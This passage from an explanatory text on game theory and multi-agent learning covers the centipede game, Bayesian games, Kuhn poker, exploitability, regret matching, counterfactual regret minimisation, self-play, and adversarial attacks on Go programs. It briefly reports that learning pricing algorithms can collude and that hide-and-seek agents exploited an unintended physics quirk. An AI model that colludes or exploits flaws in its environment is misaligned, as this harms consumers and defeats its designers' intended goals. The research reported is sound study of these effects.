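| A's payoff if that player takes | 30 | 20 | 90 | 40 | 150 | 60 |
| B's payoff if that player takes | 10 | 60 | 30 | 120 | 50 | 180 |

If B passes at step 6, both players get nothing in one version of the game, and half the pot each in the other. Either way, B does better by taking 180. A therefore takes at step 5, because taking gives A 150 and passing would give A only 60. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step, so in the subgame-perfect equilibrium A takes at step 1. A gets 30 and B gets 10, although both would get five times as much if they passed until step 5.

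It is also unclear what B should think if A passes at step 1, since according to the analysis this had no chance of happening. B could conclude that A is irrational, or that A is gambling on B passing too, but under backward induction, B assumes that A will take at step 3. Shoham and Leyton-Brown note that game theorists have several accounts of this situation, which differ in what the players know about each other's rationality and how they revise their beliefs after an event they had ruled out.

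People mostly don't play the equilibrium. In the version that ends with nothing, games most often stopped at step 2 or 3. In the version that ends with an equal split, first-round results clustered at step 1 and at the equal split. When participants played again, the share stopping at step 1 fell from 30 to 15 per cent. Backward induction predicts the same play in both versions, so it can't explain the difference.

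The researchers reproduced the results with a model in which players choose partly at random and add a fraction of the other player's payoff to their own. The best-fitting fraction was 0.1 for the version that ends with nothing and 0.4 for the one that ends with equal payoffs. Concern for the other player isn't enough without the randomness, because even with a fraction of 0.4, B does slightly better by taking at step 2 (60 + 0.4 × 20 = 68) than by passing (30 + 0.4 × 90 = 66). It would be odd for people to care four times as much about each other because the game ends differently, so the fitted fraction may partly reflect what players expect the other to do.

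In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment in a sequential social dilemma*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on the same two games with their reasoning modes switched off. GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B took at most steps, roughly in line with backward induction. However, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B usually failed a comprehension test on the rules, so their choices are poor evidence that they reasoned backwards. GPT-5.1 chose to pass at every step of the equal-split version, while the later GPT-5.4 took from step 3 onwards.

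Unlike people, most of the models played much the same way whichever ending they faced. Their play became more like people's when the prompt described a real participant's social preferences and told the model to act on them. Even then, in the version that ends with nothing, six of the eight models were further from the human results than a program that flips a coin at each step. An agent that reasons before it moves might play quite differently.

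### Information sets

In these trees every player sees all earlier moves. To represent hidden moves, game theorists group nodes into information sets. A player can't tell apart the nodes in an information set, so its strategy has to choose the same action, or the same random mixture of actions, at all of them. The congestion game becomes a tree in which user 1 moves first and user 2 has two nodes in a single information set, because user 2 doesn't know which version user 1 is running. Any normal-form game can become a tree this way.

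A player can randomise once over complete plans, which is a mixed strategy, or separately at each information set, which is a behavioural strategy. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that these are equivalent if players never forget what they knew or did. They can differ greatly for a player who forgets. In one of Shoham and Leyton-Brown's examples, an agent can't tell whether it has already moved. It gets 1 for going left twice, 100 for going left and then right, and, given the other player's best reply, 2 for going right immediately. An agent that chooses one direction in advance gets at most 2, while one that randomises separately at each move, with roughly even odds, averages about 26.

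Hidden moves also make subgame perfection harder to apply, because a player may not know which subgame it is in. Sequential equilibrium, a refinement from 1982, gives each player beliefs about where it is in each information set, including those it didn't expect to reach. Each player's strategy must be optimal given those beliefs.

### Bayesian games

Players may also be unsure about each other's payoffs. Game theorists model this with types. A player's type is whatever it knows that isn't common knowledge, which is often just its own payoffs. A Bayesian game is a tuple (N, A, Θ, p, u), in which:

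- N and A are the players and their action profiles, as in the normal form;
- Θ = Θ₁ × … × Θₙ, where Θᵢ is the set of player i's possible types;
- p gives the probability of each combination of types;
- u = (u₁, …, uₙ), where uᵢ(a, θ) depends on the types θ as well as the actions a.

Each player learns its own type and uses the prior distribution p to work out how likely the others' types are. A strategy assigns an action to every type. In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy maximizes its average payoff over the types, given the others' strategies.

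Suppose the incumbent in the entry game might be a tough type that gets 2 from a price war and 1 from sharing. If the entrant comes in, a tough incumbent will fight and an ordinary one will share. An entrant that thinks the incumbent is tough with probability q expects −q + (1 − q) = 1 − 2q from entering. It enters if q is 0.3, because it expects 0.4, but stays out if q is 0.6, because it expects −0.2. When it stays out, even an ordinary incumbent keeps the whole market.

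All players start with the same probabilities p, an assumption known as the common prior, so they can disagree only because they have different private information. The assumption is strong for agents that different companies have built and trained on different data.

One can redraw any Bayesian game as a tree in which nature moves first and picks the players' types. Card games already have this form, with the deal as nature's move and each player's hand as that player's type.

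### Kuhn poker

Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* reduces poker to a game small enough to solve by hand. The deck has three cards, which modern versions label jack, queen and king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. Player 1 can bet another chip or check, which means declining to bet. If player 1 checks, player 2 can check or bet. After a bet by either player, the other can call by matching it, or fold and lose the first chip. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

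Some choices are easy. Nobody should call with a jack or fold a king, player 2 should always bet a king after a check, and neither player gains by betting a queen. That leaves five probabilities:

- α, that player 1 bets a jack at the start
- γ, that player 1 bets a king at the start
- β, that player 1 calls with a queen after checking it
- ξ, that player 2 bets a jack after a check
- η, that player 2 calls a bet with a queen.

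As in the couple's mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities have to leave the other indifferent. Suppose player 1 bets a jack with probability α and a king with probability γ, and player 2 has a queen and faces a bet. Folding loses 1, while calling wins 2 against a jack and loses 2 against a king. Folding and calling have the same average payoff when 2α − 2γ = −(α + γ), which gives γ = 3α, so player 1 must bet kings three times as often as jacks.

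When player 1 has the queen and player 2 bets after a check, player 1 must call or fold. Player 2 always bets a king, so the two choices have equal expected payoffs when 2ξ − 2 = −(ξ + 1), which gives ξ = 1/3. The same method applied to each player's jack gives η = 1/3 and β = α + 1/3. Since γ can't exceed 1, α can be anything from 0 to 1/3. Player 1 therefore has infinitely many equilibrium strategies, while player 2 has only one.

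All of them give player 1 the same average result. This average is easiest to calculate with α = 0, where player 1 always checks first and then calls with a queen a third of the time.

| Player 1's card | Player 2's card | Play after player 1 checks | Player 1's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | Player 2 checks | −1 |
| Jack | King | Player 2 bets, player 1 folds | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | Player 2 bets 1/3 of the time | 2/3 |
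| Queen | King | Player 2 bets, player 1 calls 1/3 of the time | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | Player 2 bets 1/3 of the time, player 1 calls | 4/3 |
| King | Queen | Player 2 checks | 1 |

The results add up to −1/3. The six deals are equally likely, so player 1 loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average.

In every equilibrium, player 2 bluffs by betting the jack a third of the time after a check, even though the jack can't win a showdown. Bluffing doesn't improve player 2's result with the jack, since it loses 1 on average whether it bets or checks. It helps when player 2 has a king. If player 2 never bluffed, player 1 would know that a bet meant a king and would always fold a queen, so player 2's king would never win the extra chip from a queen. In equilibrium, player 1 can avoid bluffing only if it also never bets a king at the start.

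The optimal amount of bluffing depends on the size of the bet relative to the ante (the chip each player puts in at the start). If player 2's bluff makes player 1 fold a queen, player 2 wins the ante instead of losing it, a gain of two antes, but if player 1 has a king, player 2 loses one extra bet. Kuhn found that once the bet is twice the ante, neither player needs to bluff and the game is worth 0 to both.

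This calculation requires only payoffs and hidden cards, not a wish to deceive. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) reports that two learning programs, trained by quite different methods, both bluffed in a slightly larger poker game without being taught to. The section on communication discusses lying in messages.

Language models may bluff for reasons unrelated to the game. In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had three small open models play Kuhn poker against themselves in eight languages. One model, Qwen3-4B, bluffed with the jack more than twice as often in some languages as in others. The rules and cards were the same in every language, so player 2 had no strategic reason to change how often it bluffed.

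### Exploitability

A strategy's exploitability is how much a perfect opponent could gain against it beyond what the opponent would gain in equilibrium. For player 2 in a two-player zero-sum game, it is

maxₛ₁ u₁(s₁, s₂) − v

where s₂ is player 2's strategy, the maximum is over all of player 1's strategies s₁, and v is the value of the game to player 1. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

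Suppose player 2 never bluffs in Kuhn poker but otherwise plays its equilibrium strategy. Player 1's best response is to check with a queen and fold if player 2 bets, and to bet with every king. With a jack, player 1 loses 1 against either card. With a queen, it wins 1 against a jack and loses 1 against a king. With a king, it wins 1 against a jack, which player 2 folds, and 4/3 on average against a queen, which player 2 calls with a third of the time. The total over the six deals is −2 + 0 + 7/3 = 1/3, or 1/18 per hand. Player 1's equilibrium result is −1/18, so player 2's exploitability is 1/18 − (−1/18) = 1/9. Without the bluff, player 2 loses on average instead of winning. Calling more or less often with a queen can't reduce the 1/9.

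An equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent, but it doesn't take full advantage of weak ones, so low exploitability doesn't mean high winnings. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a program to use its record of earlier hands against the same opponent. In Kuhn poker it won about 0.38 betting units per hand from a set of flawed opponents it had met in training, while a similar program trained only against versions of itself won about 0.03.

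Exploiting an opponent can be risky, however. The player 1 who folds every queen to a bet beats an opponent who never bluffs. But if player 2 starts betting every jack after a check and folding every queen to a bet, that player 1 loses 1/3 of a chip per hand, six times its equilibrium loss.

### The sequence form

Solving Kuhn poker as a table requires listing each player's complete plans, called pure strategies. Kuhn counted 27 for player 1 and 64 for player 2, so the table has 1,728 cells. Each extra card triples player 1's count and quadruples player 2's, because a plan needs instructions for every card. With thirteen cards, player 1 would have about 1.6 million pure strategies and player 2 about 67 million.

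The sequence form avoids this by listing each player's possible sequences. A sequence is the series of a player's own actions on the way to some node, such as checking a queen and then calling. Each card gives each player four sequences, and the empty sequence at the start of the game adds one more, so each player has 13 sequences with three cards and 53 with thirteen. The number of sequences grows in proportion to the size of the tree, while the number of complete plans can grow exponentially.

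A player's strategy is then a realisation plan r, which gives each sequence the probability that the player's own choices allow it to happen. The empty sequence has probability 1. At each information set, the probabilities of the sequences that continue from it must add up to the probability of the sequence that led there. For example:

r(check queen, call) + r(check queen, fold) = r(check queen)

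To recover the probability of calling after a check, divide r(check queen, call) by r(check queen).

The sequence form also makes the equations linear, because it treats the product of the probabilities of checking and then calling as a single unknown, so the program doesn't have to multiply two unknowns together. In a two-player zero-sum game, a linear program can therefore find an equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the tree, provided the players don't forget anything. In other two-player games, the sequence form is still far smaller than the table, but the known methods can take exponential time in the worst case.

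### Stochastic games

Many systems have no natural last move, and what agents do now changes the situation they face later. A stochastic game, also called a Markov game, is a tuple (Q, N, A, P, r), in which:

- Q is a finite set of states;
- N and A are the players and their action profiles;
- P(q, a, q′) is the probability of moving from state q to state q′ after action profile a;
- r = (r₁, …, rₙ), where rᵢ(q, a) is player i's payoff from action profile a in state q.

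A stochastic game with only one player is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent acting over time. If the game has only one state, it is a repeated game, in which the players face the same payoff table every round. A player's total payoff is usually a discounted sum. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff in the next round counts 0.9 times as much as the same payoff now, and one in the round after that counts 0.81 times as much.

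Suppose the two internet users play the congestion game every round, and whenever at least one of them runs D, the router has a 1 in 10 chance of breaking for good. After that, both wait 10 milliseconds every round. With a discount factor of 0.9, both running C forever gives each user −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, and a broken router gives each −100. A user that switches to D for one round gets 0 now, then an average of 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−100) = −19 from the next round on, which is worth −17.1 today. That is worse than −10, so both running C is now an equilibrium. Both running D is still an equilibrium too, because one user can't protect the router alone.

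In this example, each user's choice depends only on whether the router is working. Every stochastic game with discounted payoffs has an equilibrium in which the players ignore how they reached the current state. But the agents would need to know P and r to calculate one, and in a new environment they usually have to learn them by acting.

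## How agents learn against others who are learning

An agent that starts without knowing the payoffs of a stochastic game, or how one state leads to another, can estimate what its actions are worth by trying them. The standard method for an agent on its own is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. After it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it updates that number:

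Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max_b Q(s′, b)]

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount factor. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state and lowers α at a suitable pace, its estimates converge to the true values, and it can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value.

The proof assumes that an action's chances of each result never change, which is false when another agent is learning too. Suppose player 2 in matching pennies mostly shows heads. Player 1's value for heads rises, so player 1 shows heads more often, and player 2 starts to lose and moves to tails. Player 1's value for heads is now wrong, and player 2's new values will be wrong as soon as player 1 reacts. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity, because the rules of each agent's environment seem to change as the other agents change.

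In zero-sum games, an agent can avoid the problem by choosing the strategy with the best worst-case payoff. Minimax-Q, which Michael Littman introduced in 1994, learns a value for every pair of actions, the agent's own and its opponent's, and plays the maxmin strategy for the resulting table. Two copies that train against each other converge to the value of the game. But like any equilibrium player, the agent usually fails to exploit a weak opponent.

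### Learning as teaching

Outside zero-sum games, it is less clear what an agent should try to learn. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) give an example in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, in which two players repeat a game many times.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down strictly dominates Up for the row player. If the row player always plays Down, an attentive column player settles on Left, and the row player gets 2 while the column player gets 1. Both do better if the row player always plays Up, even though it is dominated, because this teaches the column player to play Right, which gives the row player 3 and the column player 2.

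The ability to learn can even be a handicap. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Both get 2 if both yield and 0 if neither does. If only one yields, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. A learning agent will come to yield every time against a program that never yields, so the learner gets 1 per round and the program gets 3.

Researchers who study learning among agents have quite different aims, which Shoham and colleagues sort into five agendas:

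- computational: use a learning rule as a way to calculate an equilibrium;
- descriptive: find out how people, animals or organisations learn from one another;
- normative: work out which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other, so that nobody would gain by learning differently;
- prescriptive and cooperative: design learning rules for a team whose members all follow the designer's instructions;
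- prescriptive and non-cooperative: design one agent that earns a high payoff against the opponents it is likely to meet.

They complain that papers often don't state their aim. A typical paper proved that a learning rule reaches a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game when it plays against itself. They think this result is poorly motivated on its own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each option a third of the time, but tournament winners don't play that way. The lawyer who won a 495-person championship in Toronto in 2005 said he read his competitors' minds.

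For the last agenda, Shoham and Powers had proposed that an agent should do nearly as well as possible against a chosen class of opponents, earn close to its maxmin value against anyone else, and do well against copies of itself. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, replied that multiagent learning includes problems that game theory can't usefully frame. For example, a team of football-playing robots has far too many possible plans for anyone to write down its payoff table.

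### Fictitious play

In 1951, George Brown proposed fictitious play, one of the earliest learning rules, as a way to calculate equilibria. Each player counts how often the opponent has taken each action, treats those frequencies as the opponent's mixed strategy, and plays a best response to it. The counts need starting values. Suppose that in matching pennies, where player 1 wants to match and player 2 wants to differ, each player starts by counting one head and half a tail for the other.

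| Round | Player 1's count of player 2's heads, tails | Player 2's count of player 1's heads, tails | Player 1 shows | Player 2 shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | Heads | Tails |
| 2 | 1, 1.5 | 2, 0.5 | Tails | Tails |
| 3 | 1, 2.5 | 2, 1.5 | Tails | Tails |
| 4 | 1, 3.5 | 2, 2.5 | Tails | Heads |
| 5 | 2, 3.5 | 2, 3.5 | Tails | Heads |
| 6 | 3, 3.5 | 2, 4.5 | Tails | Heads |
| 7 | 4, 3.5 | 2, 5.5 | Heads | Heads |

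Both then show heads until round 11, when player 2 switches to tails. The runs keep getting longer, but each player's overall share of heads approaches one half, as in the equilibrium. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the shares converge to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game.

They also converge in potential games, where there is a single function P such that whenever one player alone changes its action, P changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. In the congestion game from the first section, switching from C to D always gains a user 1, so P is the number of users running D. Players don't even need to count. If they take turns switching to any better action, each switch raises P, and since there are only finitely many action profiles, they must eventually stop at an equilibrium, which is (D, D) for the two internet users. In larger games the number of switches can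 be enormous.

In other games, the share of rounds in which a player chooses each move may never settle. Lloyd Shapley showed this in 1964 with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1 and a tie or a loss scores 0.

Shares that converge can be misleading too. Suppose two warehouse robots each choose aisle A or B every round, and both score 1 if they choose different aisles and 0 if they choose the same one. With the same starting counts as above, both choose B, then both choose A, and they repeat this cycle forever. Each robot's shares approach one half, the game's mixed equilibrium, which would give each robot an average of 0.5 per round. But because the robots always choose the same aisle, they both score 0 every round.

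### Regret matching

After 100 rounds, a robot that had always chosen aisle A would have scored 50 against the other's actual choices. The difference between that and the robot's own score of 0 is its regret. In general, player i's regret for action a after T rounds is

R_T(a) = Σₜ [uᵢ(a, a₋ᵢᵗ) − uᵢ(aᵗ)]

where aᵗ is what everyone did in round t, a₋ᵢᵗ is what the others did, and the sum runs over all T rounds. A learning rule has no regret if, whatever the others do, its highest regret divided by T falls to zero or below as T grows. Fictitious play fails this test, as the robots show. Any rule without randomness fails it in matching pennies, because an opponent who knows the rule can win every round.

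The game theorists Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, proposed regret matching in 2000. In its simplest form, the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to its regret, and ignores actions whose regret is negative:

p(a) = max{R_T(a), 0} / Σ_b max{R_T(b), 0}

If no action has positive regret, the agent can choose in any way it likes.

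Suppose an agent plays rock in the first round of rock-paper-scissors and its opponent plays paper. The agent gets −1. Paper would have given it 0 and scissors 1, so its regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the second round, it therefore plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If it plays scissors and the opponent plays rock, it gets −1 again, while rock would have given 0 and paper 1. Its total regrets are now 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, so in the third round it plays them with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

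### What learners without regret reach

If every player has no regret, the record of their play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is the looser kind of correlated equilibrium, in which players must decide whether to follow the device before they hear its recommendation. A distribution p over action profiles is a coarse correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every action aᵢ′,

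Σₐ p(a) · uᵢ(a) ≥ Σₐ p(a) · uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)

To prove this, let p(a) be the share of rounds in which the players chose profile a. Player i's regret for aᵢ′, divided by T, equals the right side minus the left side, so the inequality holds when regret per round vanishes.

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player can sometimes gain by ignoring a recommendation after hearing it. For example, a device for rock-paper-scissors might pick one of the three options at random and recommend it to both players, so that they always tie. A player who must choose before hearing the recommendation can't gain by ignoring the device, because the opponent is equally likely to play anything. But a player who hears "rock" knows that the opponent will play rock too, and can win by playing paper. So the device is a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated one. Hart and Mas-Colell's original procedure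 rules out such cases by using a finer measure of regret, based on how much the player would have gained by replacing one particular action with another each time it came up. With that measure, the record of play converges to the set of correlated equilibria.

In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies also approach a Nash equilibrium. Suppose each player's regret per round is at most ε. Player 1's average payoff is then at most ε below what its best fixed reply to player 2's average strategy would have earned. Likewise, player 2 has held that payoff to at most ε above the lowest that any fixed reply to player 1's average strategy would have allowed. If both play their average strategies, neither can therefore gain more than 2ε by switching, so the two averages form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. With regret matching, ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√T at worst, where T is the number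 of rounds, so ten times the accuracy may take a hundred times as many rounds.

Low regret is less attractive in mixed-motive games, because regret is calculated as if the other players would have acted the same way whatever the learner did. In the congestion game, a user regrets every round in which it ran C, so a learner without regret ends up running D in almost every round. Shoham and colleagues point out that this rules out the cooperation that patient players can sustain in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two Q-learners that ignore each other do have regret, and in an idealised version of the prisoner's dilemma they can keep fluctuating and get a higher average payoff than at equilibrium. This possibility matters for pricing algorithms that learn to collude.

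### The replicator dynamic

Averages can hide a great deal of movement, which is easiest to see in a model from evolutionary biology. The replicator dynamic describes a large population in which a share θ(a) takes each action a. The share grows if the action earns more than the population's average and shrinks if it earns less:

dθ(a)/dt = θ(a) · [u(a, θ) − ū(θ)]

Here u(a, θ) is the payoff to action a against the current population and ū(θ) is the average payoff. The shares can also represent one learner's mixed strategy, which shifts gradually towards actions with above-average payoffs.

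Suppose player 1 in matching pennies shows heads with probability x and player 2 with probability y, and both follow this rule. The equations become

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4y − 2)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2 − 4x)

If player 2's probability of heads, y, is above one half, player 1 moves towards heads. Once player 1's probability of heads, x, is above one half, player 2 moves towards tails, which eventually pulls player 1 towards tails as well, and the cycle continues. The players never converge to the equilibrium because the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant, with any change in x(1 − x) exactly offset by the change in y(1 − y). The product is 0.0625 at the equilibrium, x = y = 0.5. Players who start at x = 0.5 and y = 0.8 have a product of 0.04, so they circle the equilibrium forever without reaching it.

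Over a full cycle, each player still shows heads half the time on average. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues point out in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) that such guarantees about averages can hold even when play is periodic, moves away from equilibrium or is formally chaotic. This does not harm someone who uses learning to compute a strategy, since they can save the average and play that, but it matters to anyone affected by what the agents do at each moment.

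### What no learning rule can guarantee

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved that no smooth, uncoupled learning rule reliably leads to Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one. A rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustments depend on its own payoffs and on everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoffs. Most learning in practice is uncoupled, since agents can often see what others do but seldom know why they do it.

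One of their proofs uses three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to choose a different action from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, all three choose each action with probability 0.5. As in Battle of the Sexes, a player's equilibrium probabilities depend on someone else's payoffs. Player 1's depend on player 3's, so a small change in player 3's payoffs would move player 1's probability of choosing one of the actions from 0.5 to, say, 0.51, and leave the other two players at 0.5.

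In the changed game, player 1's rule must leave 0.51 unchanged. The rule doesn't depend on player 3's payoffs, so it must also leave 0.51 unchanged in the original game, where 0.51 is not the equilibrium. The same argument applies to the other two players, so no player who strays alone from the equilibrium moves back toward it. For an equilibrium to attract play from every direction nearby, the players' responses to their own deviations must add up to a negative number, and here they add up to zero.

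Uncoupled learning rules, such as regret matching, can reach correlated equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell half-seriously propose a law of conservation of coordination, which says that some coordination must come from either the equilibrium concept or the learning rule.

Milionis and colleagues extended the impossibility result to rules that may use everyone's payoffs, as long as each step depends only on the current strategies and involves no chance. Their main example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. Under any such rule, either some starting points lead to cycles or to rest points that are not equilibria, or play leaves an equilibrium it had reached. They also found a range of games, rather than isolated cases, in which no such rule converges in their sense even to ε-approximate equilibria, for ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

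The theorem about exact equilibria is narrower than it sounds. It needs a game with exact ties and a demanding definition of convergence, as Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) note in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*. In games without such ties, a trivial rule always works, which is to pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it, but the equilibrium has to be found before taking even one step. They argue that the real obstacle is computational, an idea that also underlies their conjecture in the section on equilibrium.

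Neither theorem covers learning rules that use both memory and chance. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell showed that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can almost surely reach a pure Nash equilibrium if the game has one. This amounts to a search, which may be very slow in a large game. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who hold beliefs about each other's strategies for the whole repeated game and update them by Bayes' rule. Play approaches an equilibrium of the repeated game if everyone's beliefs give some probability to everything that can actually happen. This condition is hard to meet when the other agent is a program no one has encountered before.

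### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Two-player zero-sum games remain the best case for learning, and poker is one of them when two people play. Regret matching over complete plans is hopeless there because a player has too many plans. Counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007, instead keeps separate regrets at each information set. The value of action a at information set I is

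v(I, a) = Σₕ π₋ᵢ(h) · uᵢ(h, a)

where the sum runs over the nodes h in I. The factor π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that chance and the other player's choices lead to h, leaving out player i's own choices, and uᵢ(h, a) is player i's expected payoff from taking a there and following the current strategies afterwards. Leaving out the player's own probabilities lets the program learn about positions that it currently avoids.

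Suppose that, at one step of learning in Kuhn poker, player 2 holds a queen and faces a bet. Player 1 has a jack or a king, and each of those deals has probability 1/6. If player 1 bets half the time with either card, each node has weight 1/12. Calling wins 2 or loses 2, for a value of 0, and folding loses 1, for a value of −1/6. If player 2 has been calling half the time and folding half the time, the value of its current strategy is −1/12, so its regret is 1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding. Only calling has positive regret, so player 2 always calls on the next pass. Player 1's bluffs then lose money, so player 1 bluffs less, which makes folding attractive again.

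The players' current strategies keep changing in response to each other in this way. But a player's regret over the whole game is never more than the sum of its positive regrets at its information sets. If each of those regrets becomes small per round, so does the player's total regret, and the average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

Versions of this method produced the best-known results in poker. In 2015 a program called Cepheus came so close to an equilibrium of two-player limit hold'em that its makers declared the game essentially solved. Libratus beat champion players at the no-limit version in 2017, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that it used aggressive "overbets" that were not part of top-level play at the time. In 2019 Pluribus beat professionals in six-player poker, where the method is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

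### Self-play and pools of opponents

Game programs often replace the table of values with a neural network and train it by self-play, against copies of itself, so the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, covers the best-known examples: AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games, and AlphaZero, which did the same for chess and shogi.

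It can also go round in circles. A program that plays rock trains a successor that plays paper, which trains one that plays scissors. Each version beats the one before, but the third loses to the first. One remedy is to keep old versions and train against a mixture of them. The double oracle method, from 2003, chooses the mixture by solving a small game:

1. Work out the payoffs when each strategy in the pool plays each of the others.
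2. Find an equilibrium of that table.
3. Train a best response to the equilibrium mixture, and add it to the pool.
4. Stop when no new strategy does better than the equilibrium.

If the pool starts with only rock, the first addition is paper. With rock and paper in the pool, the equilibrium is to play paper, so the next addition is scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is an even mixture, which nothing beats. Later versions of the method use reinforcement learning to train each new response.

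When nobody knows the payoffs in step 1, researchers estimate them by running the strategies against each other in a simulator. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys more than twenty years of this approach. Researchers have applied it to auctions, markets, computer security and other areas. It partly answers Stone's objection, since a football coach can compare ten playing styles without listing every possible plan.

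The estimates are noisy, however. In the congestion game, running D instead of C changes a user's delay by 1 millisecond. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds, estimating that difference with a standard error of half a millisecond takes about 200 runs of each combination. An equilibrium of the estimated table also covers only the strategies included in it. Even so, Shoham and colleagues cite a program in a computerised trading competition whose makers benefited from equilibria calculated over a restricted set of strategies.

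In 2019, DeepMind used a large pool of agents to train AlphaStar to play the video game StarCraft II. Besides the main agents, the pool included "exploiters" trained only to find weaknesses in the other agents, which then had to learn to fix them. AlphaStar reached a rank above 99.8 per cent of human players.

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment of the same year, such pressure led agents to develop strategies they hadn't been taught. Two teams played in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and seekers only for seeing a hider. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps in place. The seekers then climbed onto boxes and rode them to the shelter, using a quirk of the simulated physics that the researchers hadn't expected,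 so the hiders learned to lock the boxes as well. The non-stationarity that invalidates Q-learning's guarantee was useful here, because each team's progress gave the other a new problem to solve.

### Hidden information since 2022

These methods took longer to succeed at Stratego, a board game in which each side arranges 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see. Each side has over 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. In 2022 DeepMind's DeepNash reached the level of strong human experts. Its learning rule modifies the replicator dynamic by adding a penalty for moving too far from a reference strategy. In matching pennies, a penalty like this makes the players' strategies spiral inward instead of circling endlessly.

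In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) went further with Ataraxos, a program that also learned by self-play with a penalty. The penalty was strong early in training, when the program changed its strategy in large steps, and weaker later, when the steps were small. The team found that keeping the penalty in proportion to the step size damps the cycles and chaos that hidden information otherwise causes. A second network learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. To choose a move, the program sampled several guesses, played out its options under each, and adjusted its strategy for that one decision.

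Ataraxos won 15 of 20 Stratego games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, drew 4 and lost 1. Training cost a few thousand dollars, while earlier efforts had used millions of dollars' worth of computing. Agents trained with the same techniques beat three champions at a faster version of Stratego. They also set new records in Hanabi, where players cooperate and see everyone's cards but their own, and in the Chinese card game dou dizhu, where two players team up against a third.

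Other researchers have had similar success with little computing power. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program to play a real-time strategy game with hidden information in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

### Beating superhuman programs

A program can defeat every human it plays and still be highly exploitable. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers that won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, running at superhuman settings. The attackers win by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. In the best-known attack, the attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring while KataGo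 fails to respond to the threat. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

Go has no hidden information, so an equilibrium strategy would be safe against every opponent, and self-play had not found one. This is probably because neither copy of the program steers towards these rings, so neither learns to evaluate them. The regret guarantees require a program to do well at every position an opponent could bring about, but self-play mostly visits positions its own copies tend to choose.

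KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training, but Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted in versions trained to resist it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring.

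A program's strength against people, as shown by the records in Stratego and Generals.io, is therefore weak evidence of how it would fare against another program built to exploit it. In Stratego, Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos wouldn't adapt to him and had a cash incentive to find its weaknesses, but he had only 20 games to find them. KataGo's attackers could train against a fixed copy of it for as long as they needed.

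### Opponent shaping

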